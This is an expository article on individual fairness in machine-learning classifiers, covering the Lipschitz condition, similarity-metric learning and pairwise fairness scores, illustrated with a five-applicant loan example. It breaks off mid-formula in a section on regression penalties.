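# Individual fairness: measuring whether similar people get similar outcomes, and the cost of doing so on large datasets

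## What individual fairness asks of a classifier

Individual fairness is a standard that requires automated decisions to give similar outcomes to people who are similar in the ways that matter for the task. The decisions usually come from a classifier, a program that sorts people into categories such as "approve" and "refuse", typically after learning from past records. Banks use classifiers on loan applications, and employers, courts and hospitals use them too.

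*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) relates the principle to the Aristotelian idea that like cases deserve like treatment. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) states it as an inequality. One of that paper's motivating cases was a newspaper report about a credit card company that used data on people's income and shopping to decide which cards to show first-time visitors to its website. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities toward worse credit offers.

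### The condition on every pair

The inequality compares two distances. The similarity distance d(x, x′) measures how different two people x and x′ are for the task at hand, and is zero when they don't differ in any relevant way. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply this distance, and obtaining it is itself a hard problem. The outcome distance D measures how differently the classifier treats the two people.

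Their classifier, written M, does not issue verdicts directly. It assigns each person x a set of probabilities M(x), one for each possible outcome, say 0.7 for approval and 0.3 for refusal, and a random draw with those odds settles the case. The classifier is individually fair when

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair of people x and x′.

This is the Lipschitz condition, named after the mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, which limits how fast a function can change. Many later authors multiply the similarity distance by a fixed number L, so that D can be at most L times d. A larger L makes the test less strict. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition in this form.

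Fleisher gives an example from college admissions. Two applicants have similar grades and test scores and come from the same high school, so the similarity distance between them is 0.01. One comes from a less wealthy family, but the similarity distance doesn't include wealth. A classifier trained on historical admissions gives the richer applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the poorer one 0.7. The outcome distance is 0.2, twenty times what the condition allows.

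The condition is strict because it applies to every pair of people. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, still treat the all-pairs inequality as the standard formulation, but they object that a few difficult comparisons can force large changes to a classifier and make its predictions worse. That is a real drawback, but a condition that held only on average would guarantee nothing to any particular applicant.

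The condition also limits how differently a classifier may treat similar people, but never requires it to treat dissimilar people differently. A classifier that gives everyone the same probabilities therefore satisfies it under any similarity distance. Dwork and colleagues find this convenient because a fair classifier always exists, and the decision-maker can look for the most useful one (they do so with a linear program or, using less computation, a randomised rule called the exponential mechanism). Fleisher objects that a system that recommends rejecting every college applicant satisfies the condition, even though applicants who would have done well have a fair complaint. One might answer that no college wants such a system, but his second case is harder to dismiss. In it, the makers of a tool that scores people's risk of reoffending add the same large amount to everybody's score. This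 leaves the difference between any two people's scores unchanged but makes everyone worse off without justification. The condition is therefore at best one of several requirements of fairness.

### Two ways to compare outcomes

Dwork and colleagues use two distances between outcome probabilities. The first, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two people's probabilities for each outcome. It always lies between 0 and 1. With two outcomes, it equals the gap between the approval probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 give a distance of 0.2.

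The second is a relative distance. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the larger probability to the smaller, taken for the outcome where that ratio is largest. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if one person has no chance of an outcome that the other might get. The two distances differ most for rare outcomes. In total variation, chances of 0.01 and 0.02 are 0.01 apart, as are chances of 0.50 and 0.51. In the relative distance, the first pair is about 0.69 apart, because one chance is double the other, and the second pair is only about 0.02 apart.

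The choice between total variation and the relative distance depends on the scale of the similarity distance. Total variation never exceeds 1, so it needs a similarity distance that runs from near 0 for similar people to near 1 for very dissimilar ones. The relative distance fits an open-ended scale, on which the distance is far below 1 for similar people and far above 1 for very dissimilar ones. The condition hardly constrains how differently the classifier treats people who are that dissimilar. Dwork and colleagues think the relative distance is potentially the better choice because it fits this kind of scale. It is also stricter. Total variation never exceeds it, so a classifier that passes with the relative distance also passes with total variation if the similarity distance stays the same.

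### Five loan applicants

Suppose a bank places five applicants on a credit scale from 0 to 1 and its classifier gives each a probability of approval.

| Applicant | Position on the credit scale | Approval probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The similarity distance between two people is the gap in their positions. The outcome distance is total variation, which here is the gap in their approval probabilities. The pair ratio is the outcome distance divided by the similarity distance. If it is above 1, the two people are a violating pair, meaning their outcomes differ by more than the condition allows.

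| Pair | Similarity distance | Outcome distance | Pair ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| A–C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 (violates) |
| A–D | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| A–E | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B–C | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.50 (violates) |
| B–D | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| B–E | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| C–D | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| C–E | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| D–E | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Only A–C and B–C violate the condition. Applicant C appears in both pairs, but C's probability isn't necessarily the wrong one. All ten pairs would pass if C were lowered to 0.35, or if A were raised to 0.30 and B to 0.40, and the condition gives no basis for choosing between these repairs.

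Which pairs pass also depends on how the two distances are scaled. If the similarity distance is multiplied by 2.5, all ten pairs pass. If the relative distance replaces total variation and nothing else changes, every pair except C–D fails. Whoever sets the similarity distance has to know which outcome distance it will be compared with.

Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should give rise to finite evidence. B–C is an example, because two positions and two probabilities prove the violation, whatever the other applicants' numbers are. Proving that no violation exists takes more comparisons. For the five applicants, four are enough, because the applicants sit on a single line, where distances add up. If the pairs of neighbours (A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E) pass, the other six pairs must pass too.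 When similarity depends on several characteristics, distances seldom add up like this, and any one pair may be the only violator, so a complete check by direct comparison has to cover every pair. With n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Computer scientists write O(n²), read "order n squared", for work that grows at most in proportion to the square of n. The notation leaves out constant factors and smaller terms, so it doesn't give a running time in seconds, but it does show that twice as many people can mean about four times as much work.

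### Why probabilities and not verdicts

The classifier gives each applicant a probability of getting a loan, not a yes or no, because a hard rule has to switch abruptly from refusal to approval at some point. Suppose the bank approves every applicant whose probability is 0.50 or more. C, D and E get loans, and A and B do not. The outcome distance between B and C is now 1 while their similarity distance is still 0.10, so their pair ratio rises from 2.5 to 10. All six pairs that straddle the cut-off violate the condition. Any rule that approves some of the five applicants and refuses others also violates it, because at least one pair will have an outcome distance of 1 and no two applicants are more than 0.80 apart.

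Allowing a multiplier does not, in general, make hard rules satisfy the condition either. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) studies applicants who know the cut-off and can make an effort to improve their features to get past it. It proves that under a fixed cut-off some pair violates the condition whatever the multiplier, provided that a change in a person's features always moves the underlying score by at least a proportionate amount. The outcome jumps at the point where an applicant can only just manage the effort needed to reach the cut-off, and two people on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close together.

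Their remedy is to draw the cut-off at random from a range, without concentrating too much probability on any small part of it, so that approval chances rise gradually. In the simplest case, applicants cannot change their features. Drawing the cut-off evenly between 0 and 1 on the credit scale then gives each of the five applicants an approval probability equal to their position, and every pair ratio is exactly 1.

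*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) points out that a randomized classifier may give the same person different answers on different occasions, which is unfair in another ordinary sense. The bank can avoid this by drawing one random cut-off and applying it to everybody's approval probability. B and C then receive different verdicts only if the cut-off lands between 0.25 and 0.50, which happens a quarter of the time, so their outcome distance, averaged over possible draws, is still 0.25. But the guarantee holds only before the draw. Afterwards the bank is applying a hard rule, and someone just below the cut-off is rejected. Wu and colleagues also show that a finite collection of hard rules cannot meet the condition exactly, even on average, unless every rule in it treats everyone alike. When people can be arbitrarily similar, choosing at random among 100 rules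 leaves some pair whose outcome distance exceeds the permitted limit by about 0.01.

Some will think this counts against the condition and in favour of the cut-offs. Fleisher reports such an argument from Johnson and Jordan, who observe that a strict rule of treating like cases alike, stated in terms of distances, would forbid a minimum driving age.

### How group fairness differs

Group fairness judges a classifier by comparing average outcomes between groups that differ in a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, that could be a basis for discrimination. Its best-known version, statistical parity, requires equal approval rates across groups. Statistical parity is easy to compute because it requires only two averages and no measure of how similar people are. Benítez-Peña and colleagues note that individual fairness remains much less common than group fairness in deployed systems.

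A classifier can select from two groups at equal rates and still treat individuals unfairly. Dwork and colleagues describe a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which a decision-maker deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority so that their later failures seem to justify discrimination. Carelessness can do similar damage. A bank might approve 30 per cent of each group, but choose the strongest applicants in the majority and draw lots in the minority. A strong minority applicant then has a 0.3 chance of a loan, while an equally strong majority applicant is certain of one. Their outcome distance is 0.7, although their similarity distance is zero. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, reply that the problem comes from seeking parity without accuracy. A bank that seeks the most accurate predictions subject to equal rates has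 to select carefully in both groups. This answers the case of the careless bank but not that of a malicious one, which has no interest in accuracy.

A classifier that satisfies individual fairness sometimes also gives two groups nearly equal approval rates. Dwork and colleagues prove that this happens when the groups are close in earthmover distance. Each group can be pictured as a pile of earth of total weight 1, spread over the credit scale according to where its members sit. The earthmover distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the weight moved times the similarity distance it travels. With total variation as the outcome distance, no classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition can produce a gap in approval rates larger than the earthmover distance, and if no two people are more than 1 apart, some such classifier produces a gap exactly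 that large. If A and D form one group and B and E the other, the plan that takes the least work moves half the weight from A to B, over 0.10, and half from D to E, over 0.30, for a total of 0.20. Average approval is 0.375 in the first group and 0.525 in the second, so the gap of 0.15 is within the limit.

When the groups are far apart, the theorem gives little protection. In an example from the same paper, a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and nine tenths of its members fall in a low-credit cluster that contains only a tenth of everyone else. A hostile lender can show the whole cluster an offensive advertisement. The lender then treats similar people identically, but drives away most of the minority while losing little other business.

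Forcing equal rates in such a case brings the two kinds of fairness into conflict. Xu and Strohmer illustrate the correction with predicted college grades. At each percentile, it averages the prediction for men and the prediction for women, and gives both the average. Two students with the same original prediction but different ranks within their own sex can then receive different corrected predictions. Because their similarity distance is zero, the Lipschitz condition allows no difference between their predictions, whatever the multiplier. They prove under mild assumptions that the most accurate correction to equal rates always breaks the condition in this way, unless the rates were already equal.

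Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the conflict comes from applying fairness measures bluntly and that the underlying principles agree. The theorem assumes a similarity distance that ignores group membership, so it does not refute him. Dwork and colleagues consider a distance that takes group membership into account. If a minority has had unequal access to resources, its strongest members may deserve to be treated as similar to the majority's strongest members, even when their recorded scores are lower. With such a distance, the same classifier could satisfy both requirements, and the dispute would then be about who is entitled to set the distance and on what grounds.

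## Where the distance between people comes from

How similar two people are depends on the decision being made, so a similarity distance has to be defined for a particular task. Two patients with the same heart condition may need the same treatment, but a lender has good reason to treat them differently if one has heavy debts. Dwork and colleagues point out that many institutions already use such distances, openly or not. Lenders use credit scores, colleges combine grades with test results, and advertisers assume that the buyers of one product resemble the buyers of another.

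Dwork and colleagues wanted an outside body, such as a regulator, to provide the distance because they did not trust the business making the decisions. The distance would be public, and people could dispute and revise it. Businesses would keep their commercial freedom, since one advertiser could look for people with poor credit and another for people with good credit under the same distance. Dwork and colleagues expected machine learning to help with comparisons within a group, but thought comparisons between groups might need human insight. Nine years later, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues still knew of no widely accepted distance for most tasks (*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, 2020).

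### Scaled features as a stand-in

Without an agreed distance, developers usually use Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two people's recorded features. To compute it, they square the difference in each feature, add the squares and take the square root. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) describes two earlier methods that assume a weighted version of this distance and learn only the weights. Lahoti and colleagues object that this gives up much of the original idea, which was to use a judgement of similarity that society had agreed on.

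Euclidean distance also depends on the units. Suppose the bank adds a second feature to its credit scale, how long each applicant has lived at their current address. This is 2 years for B, 12 for C and 3 for D.

| Pair | Gap in credit position | Gap in years | Distance, years unscaled | Distance, years divided by 40 | Distance, years divided by 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B–C | 0.10 | 10 | 10.00 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
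| B–D | 0.40 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With unscaled years, B is far more similar to D than to C. Dividing the years by either 40 or 50 makes B more similar to C. The outcome distance between B and C is 0.25, so the pair satisfies the Lipschitz condition if the bank divides by 40 but violates it if the bank divides by 50. Many programs divide each feature by its range in the dataset. If the longest stay is 40 years and the shortest is zero, B and C satisfy the condition. If somebody who has lived at one address for 50 years then applies for a loan, the range rises to 50 and B and C violate the condition, although nothing about either of them has changed.

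Dividing by the standard deviation, another common choice, makes the result less sensitive to one unusual person. But it still gives every feature the same influence, even features unrelated to repaying a loan.

### A distance with adjustable weights

Most methods for learning a distance use the Mahalanobis form, which generalises Euclidean distance. If x and x′ are lists of p features, then

d(x, x′) = √[(x − x′)ᵀ K (x − x′)].

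K is a matrix, here a p × p table of numbers, and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. K must be positive semidefinite, which means the expression under the root is never negative. The numbers on the diagonal of K weight the individual features. Dividing the years by 50, for example, is the same as giving them a weight of 1/2,500. The other numbers weight pairs of features, so someone with higher income and higher debts can still be close to someone who has less of both. If K gives zero weight to some combination of features, people who differ only in that combination are at distance zero.

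Because K is symmetric, it contains 210 separate numbers for 20 features, more than a regulator could sensibly write down by hand. Metric learning, a branch of machine learning, estimates such distances from data or human judgements.

### Asking an arbiter

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, makes no assumption about the form of the distance. She imagines a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the task well, has no explicit biases, and answers questions about similarity without having to explain her judgments. The arbiter can be asked for the numerical distance between a and b, but people find it hard to answer many such questions consistently. Triplet questions, such as whether a is closer to b or to c, are easier. For her main results, Ilvento assumes that the arbiter answers both kinds exactly and never changes her mind or contradicts herself,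 and that if there are several arbiters, they all agree.

Ilvento's method needs fewer questions because it can safely underestimate distances. A classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition with an underestimated distance also satisfies it with the true one. The method picks one person r, the representative, and uses the difference between x's and y's distances from r as a lower bound on the distance between x and y.

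1. Triplet questions sort everyone by distance from r.
2. The arbiter gives the distance from r to the first and last people on the list. If the two numbers differ by more than a chosen error α, the method splits the list in half and repeats this step on each half.
3. When the two ends of a stretch differ by no more than α, everyone in the stretch gets the distance of its first member.
4. The estimated distance between any two people is the gap between their numbers.

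With applicant A as the representative, the gaps reproduce every distance among the five applicants, because A is at one end of the credit scale. C is a worse choice. A is 0.20 from C and D is 0.30 from C, so the method puts A and D only 0.10 apart when the true distance is 0.50. Their outcome distance is 0.35, so the bank would wrongly count them as a violating pair. Understating a distance never causes the bank to miss unfairness, but it can force the bank to treat dissimilar people alike. To correct this, Ilvento uses several representatives and keeps the largest estimate for each pair. If she picks them at random, the number she needs depends on how tightly people cluster, not on how many people there are.

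Ilvento assumes that a program can learn to predict whether someone is within a given distance of a representative, so that the method can cover people the arbiter has never seen. She also analyses an arbiter who gives slightly wrong numbers and may call a comparison too close to decide. Most of the results still hold, with larger errors.

### Learning from people who count as comparable

Mukherjee and colleagues start from judgments that most people share, such as that a program for screening CVs should treat all first names alike. Their method FACE uses groups of comparable examples and assumes that the members of a group differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. It therefore gives zero weight in K to the directions in which features vary most within the groups. A second method, EXPLORE, uses pairs that people have labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that the chance of a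 "comparable" label is 2/(1 + eˢ), where s is the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the chance falls from 1 when s is 0 to about 0.54 when s is 1. EXPLORE looks for the K that makes the recorded labels most probable.

They tested both methods on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. FACE learned from 1,200 popular New York baby names. EXPLORE learned from 50,000 pairs of names, treated as comparable, and 50,000 pairs of one positive and one negative word, treated as incomparable. Under the distance learned by EXPLORE, or by FACE when set to ignore 50 directions, five of seven unfair associations were no longer statistically significant, including the one between European-American names and pleasant words. Harmless associations, such as the one between flowers and pleasantness, remained.

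FACE works less well when the "comparable" examples differ in ways that matter. Part of its error shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but more data cannot reduce the rest. If the variation that should be ignored is at least eleven times as strong as the other variation, this remaining error is at most 0.1, where 1 is the largest possible error. If that variation is only twice as strong, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out because the error can never exceed 1.

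In another experiment, on census records of 48,842 people, Mukherjee and colleagues used income and sex instead of human judgments to decide who was similar. They counted two people as comparable if they were of opposite sex and both earned more than $50,000 or both earned less. But if employers have underpaid women, this rule groups a well-qualified woman with less qualified men. Lahoti and colleagues had already warned against taking similarity from outcome labels, because the labels may contain the injustice that a fairness measure is meant to correct.

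Their own proposal is to ask a judge whether two people are equally deserving, yes or no. Each "yes" becomes an edge in a similarity graph, a network that joins comparable people. Sometimes a judge cannot fairly compare people from different groups, for instance because citation counts run higher in machine learning than in research on programming languages. The judge then ranks each group separately, and the method joins people at the same level, such as the top tenth of each field. This assumes that the top tenths deserve equal treatment, which is a moral judgement.

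The method then computes new coordinates for everyone. It keeps close neighbours in the original data close together and pulls together people who are linked in the graph. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between these two goals. Because the new coordinates are weighted sums of the old features, straight-line distance in the new coordinates is again a Mahalanobis distance.

Lahoti and colleagues asked a simulated judge about 5,538 pairs of people in a synthetic admissions dataset of 600 applicants. Even with about 600 pairs, predictions agreed 90 per cent of the time for people joined in the graph. They needed more judgements for real data on American neighbourhoods, where agreement rose from 59 per cent with a tenth of the residents' safety ratings to 68 per cent with all of them.

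### Asking whether i is more like j or k

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, return to triplet questions but allow the judge to make mistakes. They assume a Mahalanobis distance that depends on only a few combinations of features, and they model the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank competitors from the results of their matches. When asked whether i is more like j or k, the judge chooses k with probability

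exp(d(i, j)²) / [exp(d(i, j)²) + exp(d(i, k)²)].

If the squared distances to j and k are 2 and 1, the judge picks k, the more similar person, about 73 per cent of the time. If the distances are equal, the judge is equally likely to pick either person.

Olson and colleagues estimate K by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to K, each making the recorded answers more probable. This may be slow or fail from a bad starting point, so they first compute a rough estimate. For each person i, they set up a random walk among the other people that tends to move towards those whom the judge called less similar to i. The share of time the walk spends at each person gives that person's distance from i, up to an unknown constant. The algorithm collects these estimates in a large table, removes the constants, and uses a standard matrix calculation to extract a first version of K, which gradient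 descent then refines.

They prove that after T steps with n people, the error in K is at most a constant times e⁻ᵀ + 1/n. The first term soon becomes negligible, so the number of people limits the accuracy. The proof assumes that the judge follows the model and that the answers cover a fixed share of all possible triplets. The number of answers needed therefore grows with the cube of n.

In their experiments, Olson and colleagues generated the true distance by computer and simulated every answer. They trained classifiers to be fair under the estimated distance, then checked them under the true one. One check compared a classifier's error on a person with its error on a similar but deliberately unfavourable variant of that person. Averaged over people, the results under the two distances differed by less than 1 per cent on 13 of 14 datasets and by 6.2 per cent on the other.

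The largest pair ratio was much less stable. On credit card default data, it was 2.47 under the estimated distance and 0.95 under the true one, so the estimate produced a false violation. On one synthetic dataset, it was 13.6 under the estimated distance and 26.1 under the true one. Olson and colleagues prefer the average because the largest ratio depends on a single pair, and a small error in a short distance changes the ratio a great deal. But the Lipschitz condition applies to every pair, so a distance that works well on average may still be too inaccurate to check it.

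### How precise the answers must be

Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, separates similarity judgements, which identify the pairs of people who need protection, from tolerance judgements, which set the largest acceptable gap between their scores. Shah then asks how many answers a decision-maker needs to correct existing scores without moving them much further than necessary.

A nearly perfect correction can require far more answers than a decent one. In one constructed family of cases, n people have scores spaced evenly from 0 to 1. The protected pairs are either the first and second person, the third and fourth, and so on, or the second and third, the fourth and fifth, and so on. Asking repeatedly about just two pairs is enough to tell which pattern holds, and the number of repetitions does not grow with n. Giving both members of each protected pair the same score then satisfies the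 standard, and it moves scores at most twice as far as necessary if the tolerance is at most half the gap between neighbouring scores. Getting within a small fraction α of the smallest possible movement takes a number of tolerance answers proportional to n²/α² in the worst case. Twice as many people need four times as many answers, and cutting the excess movement from 10 per cent to 1 per cent takes a hundred times as many. This is because the tolerances become tiny as the scores crowd together, while people's answers remain as noisy as before. Ordinary datasets may be easier than this family.

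Shah also asked real people, using records of criminal defendants from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Ten annotators for each group judged the similarity of 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of Caucasian defendants, using profiles that omitted race. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.55 for African-American defendants and 0.51 for Caucasian defendants. In a separate study, 60 respondents gave 12,000 answers about acceptable gaps in risk scores, and agreement was 0.40 to 0.43. Ilvento's assumption that all arbiters agree looks unrealistic for a task like this.

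### Counting the judgements

Asking about every pair among n people takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, and without further assumptions no method can recover every distance with fewer. For example, any set of numbers between 1 and 2 is a consistent set of distances, so knowing all the others doesn't help determine the last one. Asking fewer questions therefore requires either making an assumption about the distance or accepting some error. Dwork and colleagues did not settle how many expert answers would be enough to approximate every distance to within a constant factor, and suggested allowing large errors on a fraction of the pairs.

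| Method | Question | Answers used | Pairs in the data | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilvento, one representative, 1,000 people | Is a closer to b or c? | about 10,000, plus some tens of numerical distances | 499,500 | theoretical calculation |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, FACE | Which items are comparable? | one group of 1,200 names | 719,400 | the researchers' choice |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, EXPLORE | Are these two comparable? | 100,000 | 719,400 among the names | the researchers' rule |
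| Lahoti and colleagues, 600 applicants | Are these two equally deserving? | 5,538 | 179,700 | simulated judge |
| Olson and colleagues, 120 people | Is i more like j or k? | about 842,500 | 7,140 | simulated judge |

Ilvento's method needs far fewer questions when it uses one representative, but each additional representative requires roughly another 10,000 triplet questions. With about fifty representatives, the arbiter answers as many questions as there are pairs of people, though most of the questions are easier.

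Olson and colleagues used about 118 times as many answers as there are pairs. At ten seconds an answer, one judge would need about 2,340 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to compare 120 people. Far fewer answers might be enough, since the distances in these experiments have only 57 free parameters. But every experiment used half of all possible triplets, so the results don't show how small the sample could be. Once learned, a Mahalanobis distance applies to new applicants without any more questions. Olson and colleagues also note that Kim, Reingold and Rothblum enforce fairness with a small number of queries to the distance, which is another way to reduce the judge's work.

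### Biased judges

Fleisher objects that learned distances can reproduce the prejudices of the people who supply the judgements. Collecting more answers helps random errors cancel out, but it does not remove a bias that the judges share. Suppose that applicant C belongs to a favoured group, and that judges overstate the distance between B and C by 0.15 on average. The learned distance then rises from 0.10 to 0.25, which equals the outcome distance, so the worst violation among the five applicants is no longer counted.

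None of the learning methods fully resolves this problem. Ilvento requires an arbiter without explicit biases, but Fleisher's concern includes biases that people don't know they have. The probability models of EXPLORE and of Olson and colleagues allow only for random mistakes. Lahoti and colleagues go further by proposing a separate ranking for each group, so that judges never compare people from different groups, where prejudice is most likely. This approach fails if a judge is also biased within a group, or if the top tenths of the two groups are not equally deserving.

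In their census experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues removed from the distance the combination of features that best predicted gender. This protects against one known bias, but it stops the distance from accounting for group membership when fairness requires it. Fleisher describes a university that treats a black applicant with a test score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400, because the test may be biased and black students typically have less access to preparation. A second university takes race into account because its past admissions favoured white applicants. Each can construct a distance under which its decisions satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Fleisher concludes that someone has to make the moral judgement before building the distance, and that individual fairness therefore cannot serve as a definition of fairness.

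He also doubts that one number can always express similarity, since some moral values may have no common scale. A similarity graph avoids part of this difficulty because it records only whether two people are comparable.

Fleisher still recommends using learned distances, but together with group fairness measures, which can reveal a bias that shows up only in averages. Publishing the distance, as Dwork and colleagues proposed, would also help. A loan officer's prejudice is hard to examine, but anyone can use a published K to compute how far apart two applicants are and challenge the result. Challenging it is harder when the features come from a neural network and have no plain meaning.

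### Distances that make the condition easy to satisfy

Someone can also choose a bad distance on purpose. Räz (2022) proves in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that this is possible when a system predicts scores, and argues that the condition is very weak for some choices of features and distance. For example, if the bank leaves years of residence unscaled, any two applicants whose stays differ by a year or more are at least 1 apart. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bank can approve one of them and refuse the other without violating the condition.

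The fairness condition can also become too weak by accident, because adding a feature never shortens a Euclidean distance. With 20 unrelated features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, two random people are typically about 1.8 apart, so the condition places no limit on how differently a classifier can treat the two people in most pairs.

The best protection is to have someone other than the business whose classifier is being audited choose the features and scale, and to fix both before anyone sees the results. An auditor can also compare the distance with new human judgements. If people say that B is more like C but the bank's distance puts B closer to D, the bank should explain the disagreement. Triplet answers alone cannot expose every manipulation, because multiplying all distances by ten leaves every comparison unchanged. The auditor also needs to know what gap in outcomes a given distance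 should permit, and can ask people directly using tolerance questions such as Shah's. In the COMPAS study, the typical respondent's acceptance fell to 50 per cent at a gap of about 0.04 in one panel and 0.06 in the other.

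## Turning pairs of people into a single score

Once an auditor has a similarity distance, they can compute a pair ratio for every two people in a dataset. For 1,000 people that makes 499,500 ratios, which the Lipschitz condition reduces to a single yes or no. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, object that this is little help to designers, who often have to pick the least unfair of several classifiers that all fail. These designers need a measure, a number that scores a classifier's fairness. The same pairs can yield several such numbers, which don't always rank two classifiers the same way.

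### Four scores for the same ten pairs

The simplest score is the largest pair ratio:

max D(M(x), M(x′)) / d(x, x′), over all pairs.

For the five applicants, the score is 2.5, which comes from the pair B–C. This is also the smallest multiplier L that would make the classifier pass. Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) use the score in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* under the name "Lipschitz Fairness", although a lower value means a fairer classifier.

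A single short distance can make this score unstable, as Olson and colleagues found with learned distances. If B and C were 0.05 apart instead of 0.10, the score would double to 5. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) replaces the maximum with the 0.99 quantile, the value that 99 per cent of the ratios do not exceed, "to obtain a more stable measurement". It counts a classifier as fair if this value is at most 1.

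With ten pairs the change makes little difference, since the usual method interpolates between the two largest ratios and gives 2.41. It matters much more with 1,000 people, because the top 1 per cent contains almost 5,000 pairs and each person belongs to only 999. Five people could be in violation with everyone else in the dataset, and the classifier would still pass. If those five are the only wheelchair users among the applicants, the score becomes more stable by leaving out violations that affect every wheelchair user.

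Both scores also need a rule for people at distance zero, where the ratio is undefined. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues leave out pairs with identical features. This is harmless when the distance covers every feature the classifier uses, because identical people then get identical predictions. But if the distance leaves out sex, a man and a woman can be at distance zero and still get different probabilities from the classifier. Such a pair is the clearest possible violation of individual fairness, so an auditor should treat its ratio as infinite.

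The share of violating pairs avoids the division altogether:

(number of pairs with D > d) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Here the share of pairs that violate the condition is 2 out of 10, or 0.2. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) defines individual unfairness as the probability that a randomly chosen pair violates the condition. This measure ignores how serious each violation is, so a pair ratio of 1.01 counts as much as a ratio of 10.

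The mean excess does take their size into account. It is the average, over all pairs, of

max(0, D(M(x), M(x′)) − d(x, x′)).

Pair A–C exceeds its limit by 0.10 and pair B–C by 0.15. The other eight pairs add nothing, so the mean excess is 0.25/10, or 0.025. A small error in a short distance changes this mean only slightly, and the mean can still be calculated when two people are at distance zero.

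Other measures use fewer comparisons or different ones. Consistency compares each person with a few near neighbours. Graph smoothness measures add up the differences along the edges of a similarity graph. *Measuring Model-Induced Discrimination via Efficient Fairness Approximation* (Bian and Luo, 2024) compares whole groups as sets of points.

### When the worst pair and the average disagree

Suppose a supplier offers the bank a replacement classifier that gives A an approval probability of 0.02, B 0.14, C 0.26, D 0.62 and E 0.98. The difference in probability between any two people is 1.2 times their difference on the credit scale, so all ten pair ratios are 1.2.

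| Measure | Question | Bank's classifier | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pair ratio | How bad is the worst pair? | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.99 quantile | How bad is it near the top, leaving out the most extreme 1 per cent? | 2.41 | 1.2 |
| Share of violating pairs | How common are violations? | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Mean excess | How far over the limit are pairs on average? | 0.025 | 0.080 |

The replacement is fairer when measured by the largest ratio, but less fair when measured by the share or the mean excess. B would probably prefer the replacement. C is only slightly more creditworthy than B, but the bank's classifier gives C twice B's chance of a loan. Under the replacement, their chances differ by 0.12, while the permitted difference is 0.10.

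The replacement's high mean excess comes largely from pairs of people who are not alike. The pair A–E contributes 0.16 of the total excess of 0.80, while B–C contributes 0.02. If the auditor averages over the three pairs no more than 0.20 apart, the mean excess is 0.083 for the bank's classifier and 0.027 for the replacement, which reverses the ranking. Since the principle is mainly about similar people, an average over all pairs is a poor guide unless the auditor also reports the average for close pairs.

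Averages can also hide violations, especially in large datasets. If 95 more people apply and A–C and B–C remain the only violating pairs, the share drops from 20 per cent to 0.04 per cent and the mean excess from 0.025 to 0.00005, but B is no better off. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) says that individual notions of fairness differ from others in protecting specific pairs, and averaging over all pairs weakens that protection.

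Scores can also improve because the data has changed. Arcolezi and colleagues trained classifiers on records they had anonymised, for example by replacing exact values with broad categories until each record matched several others. Their similarity-based scores, which they approximated from near neighbours, tended to improve with stronger anonymisation, largely because the records had become more alike. Meanwhile, some group fairness measures worsened by up to four orders of magnitude. Two people with identical records get the same prediction even if the discarded details were good grounds for treating them differently. Auditors can therefore safely compare two classifiers only when they score both on the same people, with the same features and distance measure.

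### Using true outcomes in place of a distance

Berk and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, do without a similarity distance. They treat two people as comparable if their true outcomes were similar, for instance if both repaid a loan, and they compare only people from different groups. Their penalty is

(1/(n₁n₂)) Σ w(y, y′) · (f(x) − f(x′))²,

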